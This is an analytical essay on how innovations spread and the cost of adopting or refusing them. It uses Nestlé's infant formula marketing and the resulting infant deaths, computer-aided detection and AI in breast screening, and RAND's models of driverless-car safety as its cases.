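A German chemist patented infant formula in 1865. Sales in rich countries peaked after the Second World War, then fell in the 1960s as birth rates dropped and more mothers went back to breastfeeding. Manufacturers looked for new customers in poorer countries. The largest manufacturer was Nestlé, a Swiss company with about 40% of the world market. Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues (2018) recount this history in *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries*.

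The companies advertised mainly on the radio and in newspapers. The pictures showed fat, happy babies with young, beautiful mothers. Rogers thought the advertisements encouraged peasant families to believe that formula would make them more like the educated city families who already used it. One slogan for Lactogen, a Nestlé brand, was "Give your baby love and Lactogen". He wrote that in many developing countries, only alcohol and cigarettes were advertised more heavily than formula.

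Nestlé also worked through hospitals. In 1969 it told shareholders that the growing number of hospital births was good for business, because mothers were easier to reach there and staff could influence how they fed their babies. Critics accused it of giving maternity wards free or cheap formula, often through "milk nurses", who were saleswomen in nurses' uniforms.

An Iowa farmer could try hybrid seed on a few acres and go back to his own seed the next spring. A mother who tries formula on a newborn may not be able to go back to breastfeeding, because her milk can dry up. She then has to keep buying formula whether or not she can afford it. Diffusion researchers had treated a small trial as the careful way to adopt something, but a trial of formula could itself commit a mother to using it.

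### Clean water and enough money

Rogers saw nothing wrong with bottle feeding in a family that could afford enough powder and prepare it hygienically, but many families could do neither. Formula could cost up to a third of their income, so they diluted it too much and the baby went hungry. The water was often dirty, and parents had no way to boil it or sterilise the bottle. Bacteria multiplied in the bottle between feeds and gave the baby diarrhoea, which can kill an infant through dehydration. Breastfed babies don't drink the dirty water, and breast milk helps protect them against infection.

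### Blame for mothers and work for researchers

At first, sellers of formula implied that mothers who breastfed instead did not know what their children needed, although breast milk was the better food. In 1961 Nestlé told shareholders that rising sales of Lactogen in South Africa reflected "the growing awareness amongst African races of the need for improving" children's nutrition.

Once babies were dying, people began to blame the mothers who had adopted formula. The mothers had used dirty water or too little powder, and many thought their babies' diarrhoea came from the evil eye, a harmful glance from someone who envied a healthy baby. Some tied a red thread round the baby's wrist as protection. Rogers warned that calling such parents ignorant and superstitious would not solve the problem, and asked why people did not blame the companies. He had criticised the same tendency to blame individuals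 in his own field.

Rogers wrote that formula companies based their advertising in the 1950s and 1960s partly on diffusion research. From the late 1970s, diffusion researchers studied how to persuade parents to give up the bottle, and some helped governments promote breastfeeding. With anthropologists, they identified belief in the evil eye as an obstacle, since parents who blamed a neighbour's envy for a baby's illness had no reason to change how they fed the baby. Rogers did not name the studies the companies used, so it is hard to judge how much difference they made. But researchers could use the same methods to promote either bottle-feeding or breastfeeding, because methods for speeding up adoption do not test whether adopting would make people better off.

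### Estimating the deaths

Anttila-Hughes and colleagues examined how infant deaths changed after Nestlé started selling formula in a country. Comparing formula-fed babies with breastfed ones would be misleading, because their mothers also differ in income, health and much else. They took the dates from Nestlé's annual reports, and the births and deaths from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask women in poorer countries about every child they have had. The 2025 revision of their study covers 2.6 million births in 38 countries. Nestlé entered 18 of these countries during the period, and the other 20 serve as a comparison.

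They used this model:

m = βN + α + γ + φ + ε

- *m* is 1,000 if the child died by the age of 12 months and 0 if not, so that averages come out as deaths per 1,000 births.
- *N* is 1 if the child was born in the five years after Nestlé entered the country, and 0 otherwise.
- *β* is the change in deaths that followed Nestlé's entry, which is what the researchers wanted to know.
- *α* is a separate constant for each mother.
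- *γ* is a constant for each year of birth.
- *φ* allows for the child's sex and position in the family.
- *ε* is everything else.

Each mother has her own *α*, which removes the effect of anything about her that stays the same between births. The estimate comes from comparing children born to the same mother before and after Nestlé's arrival, then comparing that difference with the corresponding one in countries Nestlé had not entered.

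The researchers calculated *β* separately for homes with clean water, such as piped water or a protected well, and homes with unclean water, such as a river or an open well. With unclean water, infant deaths rose by 19.4 per 1,000 births, an increase of 27%. With clean water, they rose by 3.6, too little to distinguish from chance. If formula had killed mainly by replacing breast milk, deaths should have risen in both groups, so the difference suggests that the water was responsible. Poverty could also explain the difference, but the estimate for water barely changed when the researchers controlled for household wealth and the mother's education in the 2018 version.

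In homes with clean water, the result varied by year, which the average does not show. Deaths were significantly higher, by 10 or 11 per 1,000, in three of the six years from Nestlé's entry onwards, and significantly lower in the first year. The study measured only deaths, so it does not show that formula was harmless to babies in these homes.

The researchers estimated total deaths in 1981 by multiplying the 53.8 million births that year in countries where Nestlé sold formula by the share of homes with unclean water, which works out at about a fifth, and by the 19.4 extra deaths per 1,000. The result was 212,000 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 114,000 to 310,000. Their total for 1960 to 2015 is 10.9 million, but for most of those years they drew straight lines between a few estimates.

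The 2018 version put the 1981 figure at 66,000, with an interval of 25,000 to 106,000. The two intervals do not overlap. Between the versions, the researchers widened their definition of unclean water, which had covered only surface water such as rivers, and changed the set of countries and the statistical method. A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for choices like these, so the real uncertainty is wider than either interval.

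The newer estimate may be too high. In UNICEF surveys from 1998 onwards, about 35% of babies aged four to five months drank formula or other milk in countries where Nestlé sold formula, compared with 26% elsewhere. If Nestlé's arrival changed what only 9 babies in 100 drank, the 19.4 extra deaths per 1,000 births would mean that more than a fifth of those babies died because of it, which seems too many even with dirty water. But feeding may have changed more in homes with unclean water. Other companies also often entered a country at about the same time as Nestlé, so the estimate probably includes the effect of their formula.

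The American Council on Science and Health, in *A 40-Year Controversy*, called the 2018 version "advocacy disguised as science" and said it rested on unwarranted assumptions. The size of the later revision gives the complaint some force, but the figure was revised upward, and both versions found the harm in homes with unclean water.

Earlier estimates had been much higher. Derrick Jelliffe, of the University of California, Los Angeles, told a US Senate hearing in 1978 that formula caused 10 million infant deaths a year. Stephen Joseph, of the US Agency for International Development, put the number at up to 1 million. More recent estimates often count the lives that more breastfeeding would save, regardless of why mothers do not breastfeed. The latest, from Nutrition International's *The Global Cost of Not Breastfeeding* (2026), is 383,000 child deaths a year from diarrhoea and pneumonia.

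| Estimate | What it counts | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jelliffe | Deaths due to formula | 10 million |
| Joseph | Deaths due to contaminated formula | Up to 1 million |
| Anttila-Hughes and colleagues, 2018 version | Deaths in 1981 after Nestlé's entry, homes using surface water | 66,000 |
| Anttila-Hughes and colleagues, 2025 version | Deaths in 1981 after Nestlé's entry, homes with unclean water | 212,000 |
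| Nutrition International | Child deaths that recommended breastfeeding could prevent | 383,000 |

### Rogers's own figures

Rogers was right about how formula killed but careless with numbers. He wrote that diarrhoea was often "killing up to 50 percent of all babies" in many countries. The highest infant death rate that Anttila-Hughes and colleagues give for any country, in either version, is 134 per 1,000, or about 13%, from all causes. Perhaps he meant half of infant deaths, but that is also well above the fifth to a third that they cite for diarrhoea. Formula was also not disastrous for most families who adopted it, since nearly four in five of the babies survive even under the implausible calculation above.

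He also wrote that bottle feeding had risen from 5% of babies to over 50% in many countries. This may have been true in some places. In Chile, the share of breastfed children fell from 90% in 1960 to 10% in 1968. The UNICEF figures are much lower, but they come from decades later and do not show what happened in the 1970s.

The smaller numbers help explain why parents did not see the danger. In a village with 50 births a year and no clean water, about four infants would ordinarily die, and the study's estimate adds about one more. No family could have noticed one extra death, especially where babies had always died of diarrhoea. Mothers could see that their neighbours were using bottles but not the harm that followed, whereas Iowa farmers could see a neighbour's hybrid maize standing in the field.

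### The 1981 code and the companies' defence

Activists began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977. Two years later the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, held a meeting that included formula companies and their critics. It led to WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (1981), which member states adopted by 118 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public or give samples to mothers, and health services should not use nurses whom the companies provide or pay. Any material that tells mothers about formula should cover its cost, its dangers and the difficulty of going back to breastfeeding.

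Rogers described WHO as taking a position against bottle feeding, but its code recognises a "legitimate market" for formula among mothers who do not breastfeed. Under the code, formula should be available to those who need it. Hospitals may accept donated formula for infants who have to have it, but they should make sure the supply lasts as long as those infants need it.

The code is a recommendation, so each government decides whether to make it law. By March 2024, 146 countries had adopted at least some of it, according to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024). WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026) reports persistent gaps in these laws and more breastfeeding in countries whose laws follow the code more closely. This association doesn't show that the laws caused the difference, because governments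 that pass strong laws may also do more for mothers in other ways.

Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984. Activists suspended the boycott but resumed it in 1988, saying the company was still giving clinics free supplies. In markets Nestlé entered after 1984, Anttila-Hughes and colleagues still found 12.4 extra deaths per 1,000 births in homes with unclean water. This is lower than their main estimate, but the margins of error are too wide to say the code made formula less deadly.

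Nestlé has consistently denied marketing formula unethically. At the 1978 hearing Senator Edward Kennedy asked a Nestlé executive about the company's responsibility when mothers mixed formula with dirty water, and the executive replied that it had none. Nestlé did not control the water supply, but it chose where to sell and how to advertise, and it sold a powder that needed clean water to people who often lacked it. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues suggest that companies could sell formula ready-mixed in such places, or pack chlorine tablets with it.

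A better defence is that some babies would otherwise have drunk rice water or diluted condensed milk, which may have been worse for them than formula. The study's estimate already subtracts any lives saved this way. In homes with unclean water, deaths from formula still outnumbered the lives saved.

### When formula is the right choice

Some babies need formula because their mothers have died, cannot produce enough milk, or must go back to work and cannot express milk there. A mother with HIV can pass the virus to her baby in breast milk, although drug treatment greatly reduces the risk. If she has no treatment but has clean water, formula may well be safer. If she has neither, she has to weigh the risk of HIV from breast milk against the risk of diarrhoea from formula made with dirty water.

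Like hybrid seed in Kenya, formula benefited some adopters more than others, but it could also kill a child. The outcome depended largely on the water used to prepare it, which an adoption rate does not measure. If 40% of mothers use formula in each of two towns, the towns have the same adoption rate even if one has piped water and the other relies on a river.

A breastfeeding rate has the same limitation. UNICEF (2026) reports that the share of babies fed only breast milk for their first six months rose from about 37% in 2012 to over 47%. This is probably good news, since most mothers can breastfeed and many babies still lack clean water. But the rate does not show how many of the other mothers wanted to breastfeed and could not, or had a good reason to use formula.

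## Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that searches a medical image for signs of disease and marks places where a doctor should look again. Its main use has been in screening mammography, the X-raying of women's breasts to find cancer before symptoms appear. Radiologists, the doctors who read the X-rays, sometimes overlook visible cancers, and the makers of CAD hoped the software would catch them. Most American clinics adopted CAD before anyone knew whether it helped in ordinary practice.

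### How the software marked a mammogram

The first system on the market was the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a 2023 review of AI in breast imaging, a laser scanner digitised the X-ray film, and two programs searched the image. One looked for calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that show up as bright specks and can be a sign of cancer. It needed at least three spots above a set brightness. The other looked for masses, which it recognised by their size, their edges and the lines radiating from their centres. R2 had trained the system on only a few hundred cases. The radiologist was supposed to read the whole mammogram unaided before looking at the system's marks.

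Most CAD marks were false alarms. Radiologists find only four or five cancers in every 1,000 women they screen. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculated that if CAD raised the number of cancers found by a fifth, the most optimistic assumption, it would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

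### The early studies

The first evidence came from old mammograms. Ulissey (2006), in *Computer-aided detection in mammography*, describes a study that Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues published in 2000. They collected earlier mammograms of women newly diagnosed with breast cancer, which radiologists had passed as normal a year or two before. A panel judged that in 27% of cases the radiologist should have acted on what was visible. The software marked 77% of these missed cancers, or 21% of all cases, so the researchers concluded that CAD would have led to the earlier detection of 21% more cancers. This assumes that radiologists would have acted on every correct mark, even though the software also made many false ones.

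Michael Ulissey, a radiologist, tested computer-aided detection (CAD) with a colleague at a clinic that had already bought it and wanted to know whether the purchase was worthwhile. They read nearly 13,000 mammograms, each first without the software and then with it. With CAD, they found 8 more cancers, an increase of over 19%, while the share of women they recalled for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. In later years, when the clinic was reading two or three times as many mammograms, CAD found perhaps one or two extra cancers a year. Ulissey suggested that the radiologists had improved, or that the first year had cleared a backlog. Because the first result rested on only 8 cancers, the drop could also be due to chance.

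This design measures what the software adds to a first reading and assumes that the first reading is as good as it would have been without the software. But a radiologist who knows that the software will check the image may look less carefully, and the results would not show this.

### Approval and payment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. In its announcement, the FDA (1998) mentioned the device's "potential" to reduce delayed diagnoses. Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread slowly at first, and in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms.

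In late 2000 Congress changed Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, to pay an extra $15 for each mammogram that a clinic analysed with computer-aided detection (CAD), according to *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Medicare increased its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In the clinics that Lehman and colleagues tracked, the share of all screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. US healthcare adopted this early form of machine pattern recognition quickly once insurers paid for it, although policymakers now complain that it adopts AI slowly.

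AuntMinnie's *CAD still not out of the woods, despite Oregon payor's reversal* (2007) reports that the CAD maker iCAD advertised in 2003 that a clinic with fifty patients a day could earn $7.54 for every dollar it invested. It also reports a 2004 calculation by Joanne Elmore, a professor of medicine, that a practice reading 59,000 mammograms would receive about $887,000 in CAD payments and keep more than $650,000 after buying a $200,000 machine. Medicare paid the same whether or not CAD's marks helped, so a clinic had the same financial reason to use CAD even if it was useless.

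Payment probably doesn't fully explain why clinics adopted CAD. DOTmed's *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (2010) points out that the link between payment and adoption is only a correlation, and that CAD also took up clinics' time, since staff had to feed films into a scanner and radiologists had to review the marks. The software also came built into digital mammography machines. iCAD's chief executive said in 2007 that about 90% of digital systems used CAD, compared with 33% of film systems. A clinic that wanted a digital machine could therefore count as a CAD adopter without having given much thought to whether it wanted CAD.

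AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* quotes the statistician Donald Berry, who in 2011 gave four reasons for CAD's popularity that don't require it to find any cancers. It came with the equipment, Medicare paid for it, its marks comforted radiologists, and it might help them defend against a malpractice suit.

### How people described clinics without CAD

Supporters of CAD usually described a clinic without it as failing its patients. Mark Klein, a radiologist in Washington, DC, told AuntMinnie in 2007 that the doctors in his practice would not let their own relatives have a mammogram without CAD. "By definition, there can be no downside," he said. Diagnostic Imaging's *Despite Known Clinical Value, CAD Needs More Validation* included a radiologist's warning that payment cuts might keep small clinics from having "these newer and improved tools".

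Attributing a clinic's lack of CAD to its budget is kinder than calling the clinic a laggard, which blames its doctors. But it leaves out any clinic that could afford CAD, had read the evidence and was not convinced.

In June 2007 ODS Companies, an insurer in Oregon, said it would stop paying for computer-aided detection (CAD) after a large study found no improvement in accuracy. Rachel Brem, a professor of radiology, called the decision a "gross disservice to women". ODS withdrew the plan in July and said it would wait for further well-designed studies.

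Doctors also worried about lawsuits. Ulissey wrote that radiologists asked, "will I be sued if I don't?" He compared CAD to the magnifying glass, which had spread from one radiologist to another until everyone used it, and he expected CAD to become the standard of care, meaning what a court would expect of a competent doctor. *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (Mezrich and Siegel, 2013) reported that 79.5% of radiologists who answered an online survey thought it already was, though the survey had only 45 responses, all from volunteers. Still, if common practice sets the standard, adoption by some clinics puts pressure on the rest, whether or not the technology works.

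### Fenton's study of 43 clinics

The two most important measures of a screening test are *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom it flags, and *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom it clears. A radiologist who recalled every woman would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

The study ODS cited, by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. Fenton's team examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002, and checked which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year. Seven clinics began using CAD during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after the change, and with those of the 36 clinics that never used it.

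After the seven clinics adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. They recalled 32% more women for further tests, and 20% more women had a biopsy. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84%, but only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram at these clinics after the change, too few to rule out chance. The number of cancers found barely changed.

If a clinic screened 10,000 women, 50 of whom had cancer, at the earlier rates it would find 40 of the cancers and falsely alarm 975 healthy women. At the later rates it would find 42 and falsely alarm 1,274. So even if the rise in sensitivity was real, there would be about 150 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) gives Fenton's own estimate of 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found.

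More recalls might be acceptable in exchange for finding more cancer, but CAD also seemed to make radiologists worse at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Fenton's team estimated the probability that a radiologist would rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a cancer-free one at 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. Simply recalling more women does not raise this probability.

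Critics quickly objected that the radiologists were new to CAD and less experienced than those at other clinics, and that the software was an early version (Ridley, 2007, *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*). Fenton replied that the clinics had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that leaving out each clinic's first three months made little difference.

After adoption, the share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct, rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. Stephen Feig, a radiologist, thought that most of these would become dangerous and that finding them early was therefore a benefit. Fenton answered that many might grow too slowly ever to matter. His study could not settle this because it did not follow the women long enough to see which cancers killed.

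Commercial interest does not explain who took which side. Staff at R2, the CAD maker, defended the product, but Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, was a paid adviser to the company and owned shares in it.

### Lehman's study of newer machines

Terri Gizienski, a radiologist in Pittsburgh, told AuntMinnie in 2007 that repeating Fenton's study with newer CAD would show a significant rise in sensitivity. Constance Lehman's team ran a similar test, comparing 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009.

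| Measure | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Women recalled per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | Not measured | Not measured |

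By this time CAD was no longer causing extra recalls, but it was not increasing the number of cancers found either. Radiologists may have learned to ignore most of the marks. Lehman and colleagues got the same results when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience does not explain the findings. They also estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman's team urged caution about this result, because it comes from a subgroup and doctors may have used CAD for harder cases. But CAD could plausibly have lowered sensitivity, because radiologists in an earlier experiment were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. Klein's claim that there could be no downside depended on doctors ignoring missing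 marks.

The best evidence for CAD came from Britain, where two people usually read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a trial of 31,057 women in which one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers without it. Since two readers normally find more cancers than one reader does, this suggests CAD can help under trial conditions. It does not show that CAD helped in American clinics, where one radiologist usually read each mammogram and Lehman found no gain.

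American clinics that went without CAD before about 2010 were therefore, on average, no worse for their patients, and may have spared some women a needless biopsy. Those that had asked for better evidence before buying were right to do so. Others probably could not afford CAD, so their lack of it does not show good judgement. Neither Fenton nor Lehman asked clinics for their reasons.

Adoption continued anyway. By 2016 more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography used CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

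### The Swedish trial

Newer tools use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from many mammograms which patterns go with cancer, instead of searching for features its programmers chose. The strongest test of them so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

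In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as CAD had done.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years. A test can find more cancers by detecting harmless ones, but it reduces interval cancers only by detecting those that would soon have caused symptoms.

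| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with two radiologists. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so the result met the researchers' criterion. But the range also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the difference, about 82 women against 93, as a 12% reduction.

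The clearer gains reported by ecancer were 29% more cancers found at screening and 44% less reading work for radiologists, who are in short supply in Sweden.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the table implies that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and about 5.0 in the other group. AI helped to find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer turned up in the following two years. Most of the extra ones would have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Fenton had the same doubt about the value of finding more early cancers. The doubt is weaker here because the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, not those still confined to a duct, but the trial did not measure deaths.

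### When a refusal goes out of date

A clinic that refused CAD in 2005 and refuses AI in 2026 could give the same reasons, that there are too many false alarms, too little testing, and a risk that doctors might trust the machine too much. These reasons were good in 2005, but they are now hard to defend for a screening programme like Sweden's, with two readers and too few radiologists, because the trial found no increase in false alarms or interval cancers. A refusal of early hybrid maize could become outdated in the same way.

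An American clinic with one radiologist per mammogram has more reason to hesitate over adopting AI than a clinic with two, because MASAI compared AI-supported screening with reading by two radiologists. The trial also tested only one way of using AI in one country. A different product, or the same one in a clinic with a single reader, might do better or worse.

Supporters of CAD argued in 2007 that the newer version was better, and Lehman's results contradicted them. The same argument turned out to be right about deep learning. Anyone can make it about any new version, so it is weak evidence until a trial has tested that version. Opponents can make the reverse mistake by citing Fenton's results against software that works differently.

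The two cases differ in their evidence. Researchers tested the AI software on women coming for ordinary screening rather than on a collection of old images. They assigned the women at random, which neither Fenton nor Lehman did, and compared AI with what the clinics were already doing. They also followed the women afterwards to count missed cancers as well as those found.

Evidence on interval cancers is slow to arrive. The MASAI trial published its interval cancer results more than three years after enrolling its last women in December 2022, by which time developers had usually moved on to newer versions of their software. Waiting for the results delayed the detection of some women's cancers, but adopting CAD without such evidence led to years of payments for software that did not help.

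Waiting for better evidence can also lead to opposite actions. When ODS decided in 2007 to wait for more studies of CAD, it kept paying for CAD because payment was already the normal practice. A clinic that had never bought CAD could have given the same reason for not starting. In either case, it helps to say in advance which result would change the decision. For a clinic considering AI now, that might be a trial with the same number of readers per mammogram as the clinic uses, in which false alarms and interval cancers do not rise.

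## Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Nobody counted the women whose diagnoses were delayed by waiting for a trial of breast-screening software, but researchers have tried to estimate the harm from delaying driverless cars. Roughly 100 people die on American roads every day, according to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026). If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, a city that keeps them out is allowing injuries and deaths it could prevent. Critics of pro-innovation bias need to answer this argument, because their favourite examples are cases in which holding back was wise.

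### Two errors

People can err by adopting a harmful innovation, as parents did when they mixed infant formula with dirty water, or by rejecting a beneficial one, as Americans did by not wearing seat belts. Rogers wanted researchers to take rejection seriously, but a researcher who looks only for harmful adoption may excuse rejections that kill people.

The victims of rejecting a technology are usually harder to identify than the victims of adopting it. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, there is a named victim, a police report and probably a video. If a drunk driver kills a pedestrian in a city that has refused driverless cars, the police report records the drinking, but nobody can tell whether a driverless car would otherwise have been on that street, so nobody blames the refusal. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash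 less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complained that Americans had expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the record of human drivers.

According to Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, people also judge crashes one at a time, asking whether they would have avoided each one themselves. By that standard, a car that prevents a hundred drunk-driving crashes does badly if it causes one that a sober driver would have avoided.

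Harmful adoption can hide its victims too. The extra deaths from infant formula showed up only in surveys of whole countries.

### The RAND model

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, estimated the cost of waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared letting people buy driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

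Leaving out details such as changes in how much people travel, the calculation for one year is:

lives saved = D × s × g

- *D* is the number of people who would die if humans drove every mile.
- *s* is the share of miles that driverless cars drive.
- *g* is how much safer those cars are, so 10% safer is 0.1.

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If *D* is 37,000, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 185 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes late, when the cars are much safer and widely used, and early release helps mainly by bringing that stage forward.

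RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than humans | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

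Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

These results depend on the model's inputs. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt driverless cars or how fast the cars will improve. The user supplies those figures, along with the growth of travel and the future safety of ordinary cars. In both scenarios above, driverless cars eventually account for 80% of all miles driven. Griliches estimated his adoption ceiling for hybrid maize from what farmers had planted, but Kalra and Groves had no adoption data from which to estimate one.

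The researchers also assumed that cars improve mainly by driving, so putting more of them on the road makes them safer sooner. Waiting would cause extra deaths unless the cars improved quickly without widespread release, which the researchers thought implausible.

A practical difficulty is that nobody could tell whether a new car was 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock had calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a driverless car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates are involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. Distinguishing a 10% improvement on that rate from chance would take roughly 16 billion miles, nearly sixty times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A larger improvement can be detected in far fewer miles,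 so a regulator who insists on proof will in practice require cars that are much more than 10% safer.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had been an engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said neither the spouse nor the companies influenced the report. Google's project later became Waymo, which now cites the RAND study on its safety page to explain why it does not wait for perfect cars.

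### If early crashes cause a backlash

The model's inputs do not include public anger, although a user can approximate it by slowing adoption. Groves worried that the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years" if people were not ready for early deaths (Transport Topics, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). RAND had already raised the danger of a backlash in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), which suggested that releasing cars slightly *worse* than human drivers might save lives in the end.

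The two scenarios allow a rough calculation. Suppose late release is certain to save 580,000 lives, while early release either saves 1.1 million or saves almost none because a backlash ends driverless cars for good. Early release then saves more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash is above 47%. If the backlash is only temporary and the cars still save 300,000 lives by 2070, that threshold rises to 65%.

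So the risk of a backlash has to be very large to justify waiting twenty years, but a shorter wait is easier to justify. The late scenario loses 520,000 lives over twenty years, or 26,000 for each year of delay. That is about 2.4% of 1.1 million, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a permanent backlash by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "a middle ground" might save the most lives, because the public may not tolerate cars that are only slightly better than human drivers.

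### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The company says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, and it publishes its own comparison with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a separate comparison, covering 2021 to 2024, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

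| Crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Waymo's comparison, to June 2026* | | | |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| *IIHS comparison, 2021–2024* | | | |
| Crash that a person would normally report | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

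Crash records for human drivers and driverless cars are not directly comparable. Companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact, including scrapes that an ordinary driver would not mention, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes serious enough to leave a record. Its human benchmark uses police reports from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the injury figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study of this kind by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles.

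Teoh's team read the written account of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes involving driverless systems from several companies met that standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver inside, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was about the same in Austin, where the sample was small.

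Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure by only about half, so most of the gap probably comes from which streets each counted. Even so, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was about 76% lower than the human rate in the IIHS data and 90% lower in Waymo's own data.

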